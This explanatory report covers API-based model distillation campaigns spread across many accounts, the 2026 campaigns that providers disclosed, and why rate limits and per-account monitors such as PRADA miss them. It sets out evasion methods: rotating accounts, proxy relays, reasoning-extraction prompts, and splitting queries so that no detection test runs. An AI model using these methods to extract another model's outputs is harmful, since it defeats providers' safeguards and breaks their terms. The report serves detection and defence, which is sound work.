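# Detecting model distillation that is spread across many accounts

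## What is distillation through an API, and why is it spread over many accounts?

Model distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. An outsider can do the same with any model that a company offers through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and get answers back. The outsider never gets the model's parameters, but a student can train on the answers alone.

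Outsiders who distil a model at scale without permission seldom send all their queries from one account. A campaign is all the queries that one operator sends to collect training data, whatever accounts they pass through. The campaigns that providers disclosed in 2026 typically used hundreds or thousands of accounts. Spreading the queries out can make each account look like an ordinary user's, so the provider has to combine evidence from many seemingly unrelated accounts to recognise the campaign.

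### How a student learns from a teacher

The operator chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants the student to learn, such as ten thousand mathematics problems. A script sends them to the teacher and stores each answer with its prompt. The operator then fine-tunes the student on these pairs, which means training an existing model further so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. With enough varied pairs, the student also improves on problems it never saw.

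Operators often want the teacher's reasoning trace as well as its final answer. The trace is the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and it is the most valuable material because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, it can contain information that the answer leaves out. Users normally see only a summary of it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes how operators try to get the rest. They ask for step-by-step reasoning along with the answer, submit draft reasoning for the teacher to correct, or have the teacher grade other models' work and explain its criteria. Some campaigns collect problems as well as solutions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they may generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises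 on tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

Researchers studied the same procedure on simpler models under an older and broader name, model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour by querying it. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) attacked five image classifiers. They sent each one 100,000 photographs from a public collection, recorded the probability it gave to every category, and trained a copy on the results. The copies were 75% to 97% as accurate as the originals. The copy of a bird species classifier scored 70.9%, compared with 77.2% for the original, although only 1% of the species appeared among the photographs' labels. The copies were less accurate when the API returned only the name of the most likely category.

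That last result is relevant to language models. A company that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activations or full probabilities, whereas an outsider usually gets only text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the quality of the outsider's student then depends partly on how many outputs the outsider can obtain.

The number of question-answer pairs needed also depends on what the student can already do. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes fine-tuning a very small language model that at first solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. It gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 pairs, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. A slightly larger model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from 100 pairs and nothing more from 900, because it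 only had to learn the format of the answers. The pairs came from published datasets, not a live teacher, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of a real campaign, but they do suggest why an operator who wants to transfer a new skill keeps sending queries.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

Whether distillation is permitted depends on the provider's consent, not on the procedure. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive open-source licence, and adds that developers may allow others to distil a model for a specialised field such as the life sciences. Anthropic wrote in June 2026, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that using its model Claude to develop competing models violates its terms of service. It also offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad,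 so a laboratory there would break its rules just by using Claude commercially, even before training a model.

Providers define forbidden distillation slightly differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses "attack" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. If a start-up openly trained a small product on a few thousand answers, against the provider's terms, that would fit OpenAI's definition better than Anthropic's.

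Not everyone accepts the moral case behind the prohibition. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that the American laboratories could also be accused of training on material they had no right to, such as pirated books. For detection, a bigger problem is that every method on the Frontier Model Forum's list also has benign uses. A maths tutor who asks for worked solutions to five hundred exercises sends much the same prompts as a distiller, and so does a company that uses a model to grade its own chatbot's replies.

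### What the provider sees

The smallest unit in a provider's records is the request, which is one prompt and its answer. Requests are grouped into sessions, and a session is one conversation or one continuous run of requests on an account. Software identifies itself with a key, a secret string that serves as an account's credential. Accounts may belong to an organisation. For example, a small software firm might register as one organisation with an account for each of its three employees, and one employee might create a key for the chatbot on the firm's website. Every visitor who talks to that chatbot starts a new session, and all of those sessions reach the provider under the same key.

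For each request, the provider can log the text, the key, the arrival time and the time the answer finished. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, stresses that this log doesn't show which worker sent the request. A worker is one running copy of the program that sends requests. Eight workers may take turns on forty keys, or one key may carry the traffic of a hundred people. Legitimate companies also divide a queue of jobs among several of their own keys, and Khilar included such a company in the experiments because its traffic looks exactly like a distillation campaign's.

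Providers also hold payment, network, device and sign-up data. These linking records can connect accounts to one operator even when the requests show no connection, unless the operator has kept the records for each account separate.

### Why an operator divides the work

An operator who wants a million answers soon reaches a rate limit. This caps requests, tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) or spending per unit of time. A second account usually brings a second allowance. Anthropic found accounts sending synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods, and interpreted this as "load balancing", meant to increase throughput and reliability as well as to avoid detection.

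Spreading requests over many accounts also protects a campaign against bans. If the provider closes one account, the operator loses a small part of its traffic and opens another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes operators who also divide their requests among several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically when one path closes.

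Distillers also use many accounts so that no single one stands out. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 passed through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in a campaign against OpenAI that July, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning. That is about four attempts per user, too few to trigger any volume limit.

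Finally, regional bans push operators towards intermediaries that already hold accounts. This affects who is behind the colluding accounts (those that serve a single campaign). There are three arrangements.

One operator opens or buys many accounts and divides a list of prompts among them. A client program, the dispatcher, assigns an API key to each request. The simplest dispatchers cycle through the list of keys. Because one party chose the prompts and one program sends them, the accounts tend to share topics, templates or timing.

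**Cooperating users** each have a genuine account and pool the answers they receive. In the closest documented case, Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that third parties held on legitimate accounts. If the account holders asked their own questions for their own reasons, their traffic contains no common list of prompts or shared infrastructure for the provider to find.

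In a **relay**, a reseller or proxy service forwards its own customers' requests through accounts it controls. The US agencies describe a grey market of such proxies, known as "transfer stations", which get round regional restrictions. A distiller may be one customer among many. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. The distiller can also be the relay, in which case it doesn't need to write any prompts because its customers supply them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), a press account of Anthropic's September report, Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of secretly redirecting requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. Almost 300,000 requests went through 5,380 accounts in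 ten days, or about six per account per day. Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

### The detection problem

An operator sends N queries through K of the A accounts that a provider serves. The provider knows neither K nor which accounts belong to the campaign. Khilar studies the hard case, in which the provider's records fail to link the accounts and only the queries remain. In those experiments, K was 50 and N was about 1,640 a week, so each colluding account sent about 33 queries a week, as many as a typical user. The provider can't feasibly test every possible group, because 1,000 accounts contain about 10<sup>85</sup> different groups of 50, and it has no reason to look for groups of that size in particular.

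To compare queries by meaning, a detector turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its coordinates. Queries with similar meanings have nearby coordinates, so "How do I halve a cake recipe?" is close to "What is half of three quarters of a cup?" and far from a question about a parking fine. The detector can then find accounts that keep sending similar queries, even if they never repeat a sentence.

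The detector also needs a window, the set of queries that it examines together. A shopkeeper may see nothing odd in one customer buying two packets of cold medicine, but may notice from a week's receipts that forty customers did the same. Khilar's window is one week of traffic.

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The number of false alarms at a given rate depends on whether the cases are weeks or accounts. Khilar aimed for a rate of 1% of weekly windows, or about one false alarm every two years. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent accounts would flag 1,000 out of every 100,000.

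A per-account monitor judges each account only by its own queries, so it can miss distillation spread over many accounts. In the chat logs that Khilar used, 1.48% of ordinary queries fell into the region of mathematics that a distiller would want. An innocent account that sends 33 queries a week would therefore send about 0.5 such queries a week on average. Suppose 50 colluding accounts each send three. If users picked their topics independently, about 1.3% of innocent accounts, or 1,300 in every 100,000, would also reach three by chance, too many for a provider to suspend. Together, however, the 50 colluding accounts send 150 such queries, while 50 innocent accounts would send about 24 on average and rarely more than 40.

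This comparison holds only for a group chosen beforehand. A provider that picked the fifty most mathematical accounts out of 100,000 would find a total of that size every week, with or without a campaign. A group detector therefore has to look for something that fifty unrelated enthusiasts would lack, such as a common template or the same narrow choice of problems. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest a campaign.

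Finding such patterns takes effort, because the provider has to search an enormous volume of requests. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) considers this effort reason enough to plan for detection failing as well. Innocent users also do not pick their topics independently. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination, and it means that a distillation campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group of the same week.

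## What did the campaigns disclosed in 2026 look like?

Most public knowledge of distributed distillation comes from Anthropic, which described three campaigns in February 2026, another in June, and the methods of seven Chinese laboratories in September. Google and OpenAI disclosed less, and US security agencies also made accusations. Some campaigns sent hundreds of requests a day through each account, while others sent about as many as an ordinary person would.

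### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

In February, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It gave no dates and didn't break down the 24,000 accounts involved by company, so outsiders can't calculate a daily rate. The accounts averaged just under 700 exchanges each overall, but Moonshot's averaged at least 3,400 because it had only "hundreds" of them.

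Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together and who was using them. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic then used request metadata, which is information sent with a prompt but not part of it, to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Their metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

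Anthropic linked one campaign to MiniMax using metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models quickly, but they don't usually switch together.

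Anthropic adds that it compared IP addresses, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It seems to have used the prompts to detect that Claude was being distilled and the other records to identify who was doing it. So none of the three campaigns matches the hard case that Khilar studies, in which a provider has only the queries. This may be partly a selection effect, since a campaign that left no records linking its accounts would be less likely to be disclosed.

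### Alibaba's fixed prompt

In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic then accused Alibaba of distillation. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That is about as many accounts as the three February campaigns used together.

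The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and called this the largest distillation attack it had measured. On the busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the June and September counts fit together. If both are complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or more than 2 million a day. That is possible, given a daily peak of nearly 3 million. Anthropic may also have found more of the earlier traffic after it sent the letter.

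Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request, so thousands of accounts had a conspicuous feature in common even though the tasks ranged from software engineering to long jobs for AI agents. The prompt made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before it gave the final answer, and the operators turned the saved reasoning into training data for Alibaba's Qwen models.

The accounts came from two main pools. The first held nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies that make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access from the same proxy networks. A provider that links a pool of accounts may therefore have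 found a proxy service rather than a single company, and still has to work out which company sent which request.

### Relayed and replayed conversations

The prompts sent through Moonshot's relay gave Anthropic less evidence, because Moonshot's customers had written them. Most of the relay's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic found that the forwarded traffic included internal code and live passwords from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company.

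The relay accounted for part of the more than 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July. That total covers everything Anthropic counted as distillation by Moonshot, though Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* treats all of it as forwarded customer requests. Moonshot also saved at least some of the forwarded exchanges and used them to recover reasoning that Anthropic had withheld.

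DeepSeek did something similar on a larger scale. Its software looked for customers who used DeepSeek's models through outside coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July, about eighty times as many as in the whole campaign it disclosed in February.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later replayed them to Claude to create training data. It sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days in March and April. Most of the traffic began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect prompts from developers abroad.

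Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, used far fewer accounts, rotating through 273 over ten days to extract and clean reasoning traces. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, of which 770,609 passed through the cleaning step.

Anthropic gave no counts for the remaining two cases. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious links to MiniMax. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the service was meant to collect conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it needed no colluding accounts to get them. The vendors had obtained the transcripts from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude.

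### How much each account sent

The following rates divide Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts and days.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | 3,500 assumed | 92 | about 470 |
| Zhipu, reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
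| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

The figure of 470 is only rough because it assumes that Alibaba used as many accounts every day as it did on the busiest day. Alibaba certainly used more than 3,500 accounts in total, since its first pool alone held nearly 5,000. Zhipu's rate is uncertain in the other direction. If the 273 accounts carried all 3 million of its exchanges, each handled about 1,100 a day.

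Alibaba's spring traffic averaged 26 exchanges per account per day, but a working account probably sent more. Operators replace banned accounts, so the 25,000 accounts used over 45 days weren't necessarily all active at once. If 3,500 were active at any time, each would have sent about 180 exchanges a day.

Even so, the rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A person typing questions by hand is unlikely to send 860 in a day, although a coding agent working for one developer can make hundreds of requests. A provider could set a volume limit that would catch Alibaba's accounts on the busiest day, but the limit would also affect the provider's heaviest legitimate customers. No sensible limit would catch the relay's accounts, because six requests a day is close to what a typical user sends in Khilar's chat logs.

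### Google, OpenAI and the US government

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives few details of a campaign in which an operator used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. The operator told Gemini to keep its thinking in the same language as the user's question. Google concluded from the breadth of the questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

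Google did not say who was behind the campaign. It also did not say how many accounts were involved, so the campaign may not have been spread across many accounts. Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, whereas Anthropic's disclosures concern only Chinese laboratories.

On the same day, 12 February, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies used unauthorised resellers and had moved from collecting reasoning traces towards longer pipelines that generate data, clean it and train on preferences. These claims agree with Anthropic's, but Computer Weekly reports no counts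 of accounts or requests to compare.

The US government took up the accusations in April, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. In its September report, Anthropic accused the same companies except StepFun, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime.

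The agencies describe which models they say each company used and for what. Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve skills such as software engineering and customer service dialogue. StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model, and tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

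These attributions don't include the number of accounts used, and at least one of them contains a mistake. The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the stated period would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed an OpenAI account to use it.

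### Replies from the accused

The accused companies mostly gave reporters no immediate answer. Alibaba didn't respond at first to Reuters about the June letter, and none of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg about the agencies' accusations (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot issued its denial about Kimi K3 before Anthropic published its account of the relay.

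Chinese officials have answered more forcefully. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander". In September, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang told Bloomberg that the agencies' accusations were a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a longer reply to the Alibaba accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). They interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who defended distillation as a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of protecting its lead by denying rivals the means to catch up. His argument doesn't address whether Alibaba's operators controlled the 25,000 accounts.

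### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic has motives for making these accusations, since it competes with the companies it accuses and in February used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. In the June letter, it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories and close loopholes in their access to chips, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to elaborate on the accusation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, links the dispute to the company's planned stock market listing, since investors will want to know how well it can defend its lead.

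Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical reaction online and notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Companies outside China also distil competitors' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. These points weaken the moral complaint but have no bearing on whether the campaigns happened.

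The lack of published evidence is a more serious problem. In its September report, Anthropic listed the web domains and a network address behind a fraudulent dating-app business so that others could look for them. For the distillation campaigns, it published only example prompts and a description of its findings. It may have had a good reason, since an operator who learned how it was detected could change its methods. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators privately with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. But no independent researcher can check that the 24,000 accounts belonged to three companies, or how many innocent accounts Anthropic included by mistake.

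Anthropic's totals for requests and accounts are probably reliable as counts, because a provider can count both in its own logs. Grouping the accounts and naming the company behind them require inference. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and OpenAI and the US agencies accuse several of the same companies. That agreement is weaker evidence if the agencies relied on data from Anthropic and OpenAI. The claims about which Chinese models benefited, and by how much, are the hardest for Anthropic to establish from its side of the API.

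### How much the data helped

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate the benefit of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total for the February campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data was about 20 billion tokens. Lambert concluded that the two companies had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing.

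He doubted, however, that distillation was crucial even for Moonshot and MiniMax. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly make a student worse, so a laboratory has to experiment before it can use them well. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, which requires the student to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them.

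Lambert wrote in February, when the known campaigns were much smaller. If exchanges are as long as he assumed, Alibaba's 151 million would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. His objections about quality would still apply at that scale, especially since Zhipu and Xiaomi used many of their exchanges to clean or grade data they already had. Anthropic wrote in September that its own experiments had produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no figures for those experiments.

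## Why do limits on a session or an account not stop a campaign?

Providers cap how much each account can use, and researchers have built monitors that search each account's queries for signs of copying. An operator can get around both by adding accounts, because each new account has its own allowance and no query history. Extra accounts cost money, though, so limits still make a campaign more expensive.

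### How rate limits work

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a common method called a token bucket (unrelated to text tokens). The bucket holds a customer's allowance. Each request takes some of it out, and the bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. If the bucket is empty, the provider rejects the request and the customer's software has to wait. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, in which case most of a burst of 60 would fail.

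Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. It also sets a monthly spending cap and a ramp limit, which lets a customer exceed its recent peak by only a set amount each minute. A customer who reaches the spending cap has to wait until the next month or ask for a higher cap.

These limits depend on the customer's tier. Anthropic moves customers to higher tiers as they build a history, and may start new ones on an Evaluation tier with lower limits than the standard ones. OpenAI bases its tiers on past payments, according to *Rate limits*. A customer who has paid $5 may use $100 a month, and one who has paid $1,000 may use $200,000. Google requires a waiting period as well as payments. Its cap for the Gemini API starts at $250 and rises to $2,000 once a customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. The next tier, with a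 cap of at least $20,000, requires $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait.

Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and protect customers from accidental overspending. The low starting limits are partly a defence against fraud. But a rate limit only measures how much a customer uses, and a distiller can use the same amount as a company that summarises its support tickets.

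### How many accounts a million queries need

Suppose an operator wants a million answers in 30 days. Each prompt has 1,000 tokens, each answer has 2,000, and each pair costs five cents. The table shows how many accounts the operator would need under Anthropic's limits for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Start tier, the lowest standard tier. Each account must belong to a different organisation, because accounts in the same organisation share one allowance.

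| Limit | Allowance per organisation | Accounts needed at the limit | Accounts needed at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,000 a minute | 1 | 1 |
| Input tokens | 2 million a minute | 1 | 1 |
| Output tokens | 400,000 a minute | 1 | 2 |
| Spending | $500 a month | 100 | 1,000 |

The per-minute limits hardly matter. At 4,000 requests a minute, one account could send all one million prompts in just over four hours, although the limit on output tokens would extend that to about three and a half days. Only the spending cap forces the operator to divide the work. The answers cost $50,000, which equals the combined monthly cap of 100 organisations. To keep every account at a tenth of the cap, the operator would need 1,000 accounts, each sending about 33 queries a day. If each query cost one cent instead of five, it would need 20 accounts at the cap or 200 at a tenth of it.

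An operator with an established account needs far fewer accounts. Anthropic's Scale tier lets an organisation spend $200,000 a month, so one organisation could pay for the whole campaign, and three could split it while each stayed below a tenth of the cap. Providers expect some customers to work in bulk, and Anthropic's batch service lets even a Start tier customer queue 200,000 requests at once.

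The campaigns disclosed in February used about 24,000 accounts, many more than a spending cap alone would require. If each of their 16 million exchanges had cost five cents, the total would have been $800,000, which 1,600 Start-tier organisations could spend in one month. The operators may have used more accounts partly because limits were lower at the time, accounts were being banned, and they wanted to look like ordinary users.

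### A monitor for one customer's queries

A provider can also examine what each customer asks. The best-known early monitor of this kind, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), was designed to detect model extraction from image classifiers. At the time, attackers typically started with a few real images and altered them to make many more, to learn where the model switched from one category to another. Each alteration was a fixed size, so the new images lay at unusually regular distances from the old ones.

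PRADA looks for this regularity in each client's queries. Suppose a client sends a picture that the model classifies as a handwritten 7. PRADA compares it with earlier 7s from the same client and records the distance to the most similar one, based on pixel differences. To save memory, it keeps only images that differ enough from those already stored. With ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but an attacker's altered images produce spikes at particular distances.

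Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that are over three standard deviations from the average and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest. The test calculates

W = (Σ a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>(i)</sub>)² / Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²

where x<sub>(i)</sub> are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their average, and a<sub>i</sub> are constants that describe how sorted values from a bell curve should be spaced. W is close to 1 if the distances fit the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold, which Juuti and colleagues set at 0.96 for a model that recognises digits and at 0.87 to 0.94 for one that recognises traffic signs.

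The monitor worked well when each attack came from a single client. It detected two attacks on the digit model after 120 and 130 queries, with no false alarms among the simulated ordinary clients. Most attacks on the traffic-sign model took 430 to 550 queries to detect. In each case the alarm came soon after the attacker switched from real images to altered ones. A slower attack, which started with thousands of random images, went undetected for more than 5,000 queries.

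One attack on the traffic-sign model went undetected at the lowest threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught it after 440 queries, but also caused many false alarms in a simulation of a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Those pictures are close to each other and far from pictures of the next sign, so their distances don't follow a bell curve either.

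### How dividing the queries starves the test

PRADA can't test a client until it has 101 distances between that client's images. The first image in each category has no earlier image to compare with, so a client that uses all ten digits has to send at least 111 queries before the test can run. One of the attacks on the digit model used 1,600 queries. If 16 clients had sent 100 each, the test would never have run for any of them. It also wouldn't run if a million queries were divided evenly among 10,000 accounts.

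The provider could lower the minimum, but a small number of distances from an innocent client can easily deviate from a bell curve by chance. Waiting for more requests helps only if the accounts stay in use. In Moonshot's relay, each account handled an average of about 56 requests over ten days, roughly half of what PRADA needs.

Dividing the queries also weakens the evidence in accounts that do pass the minimum. In PRADA, an altered image counts as evidence because of its distance from the original. If the two images go through different accounts, PRADA never compares them, and the spike in the distances shrinks. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough clients could circumvent their monitor.

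PRADA also misses some attacks that come from one account. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences against model stealing, it is unsuited to detecting attackers who use natural images from another source, such as pictures of clothing sent to a digit classifier. These queries don't have the regular distances that PRADA is designed to detect. A distiller who sends a language model prompts from an existing collection of mathematics problems doesn't need to make tiny alterations either. Other per-account monitors caught almost nothing when Khilar tried them on real chats with simulated campaigns.

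### Early warnings about distributed extraction

Buse Gul Atli and colleagues, including all four developers of PRADA, soon took a different approach. Their detector checks each image separately for whether it resembles the data the model was built for. An attacker can't evade it by adding accounts, because the result doesn't depend on who sent the image. For a classifier of bird species, it flagged 93% of the attacker's assorted photographs and wrongly flagged 7% of ordinary bird photographs. For traffic signs and retina scans, it flagged 99% of the attacker's images and 1% of ordinary ones.

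The approach depends on the model having a narrow purpose. For a classifier with 256 varied categories, the detector caught only 63% of the attacker's images and wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary ones. An attacker who collected bird photographs to query a bird classifier would also look like a legitimate user. The need for a narrow purpose is a serious problem for language models, because customers can ask a general-purpose model about almost anything, so few prompts are clearly out of place.

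Atli and colleagues concluded in 2019 that highly distributed attacks were unlikely to be detected, even if providers kept a history of each client's queries. They considered making customers pay in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make it uneconomical to use many accounts. But the charge would exclude honest customers who couldn't afford it. They expected authentication and rate limits to slow an attack but not stop it.

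As late as 2023, *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues) reported that no extraction detector combined evidence across users. A defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, already kept one history of all users' queries, and its developers had suggested doing the same with the extraction detector PRADA. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a shared history could leak information about other people's queries.

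Two methods are partial exceptions to their finding. Juuti and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Kesarwani and colleagues, that measured how much of the input space combined requests had explored. It worked for decision trees, a much simpler type of model, and its developers hadn't measured the false-alarm rate. Khilar also cites FDINet, a 2023 method that tests pairs of clients for collusion. A provider with 100,000 accounts would have about five billion pairs to test.

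### What limits still achieve

A limit makes a campaign more expensive because every extra account needs an email address, a payment method and someone to maintain it. Suppose this costs $10 per account. An operator who spends $500 on queries through each account pays 2% extra. If the operator cuts that to $50 to attract less attention, the overhead rises to 20%. At six requests a day and five cents per request, an account uses $9 of queries in a month, which is less than the $10 it cost to set up.

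The $10 is an assumption, and a proxy service can spread the cost over many customers. Still, the calculation shows why quiet accounts are expensive. Identity checks increase the cost if the operator needs a different person or document for each account. Bans also increase it, because a replacement account has to start on a low tier and, under Google's rules, would need at least 30 days to reach the highest tier.

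Lower limits also affect honest customers, often more severely than distillers. If a provider cut its spending cap to a tenth, a distiller could open ten times as many accounts. A company that classifies a million support messages a month would break the rules by doing the same, so it would have to ask for an exception or stop. On Anthropic's API, a customer who reaches the cap and can't get it raised loses access until the next month, and so does any product the customer has built on the API.

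Providers can make it harder for customers to multiply their allowance by applying limits to something harder to replace than an account. A limit on each session is the weakest, since anyone can start a new conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI set limits for each organisation, which cover all of its users and keys together. Google goes further with its spending cap, which applies to an entire billing account, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. A customer therefore can't get a larger allowance by creating more projects. Microsoft is less strict with OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud platform. It sets quotas for each subscription and region, so a customer with several subscriptions has several quotas.

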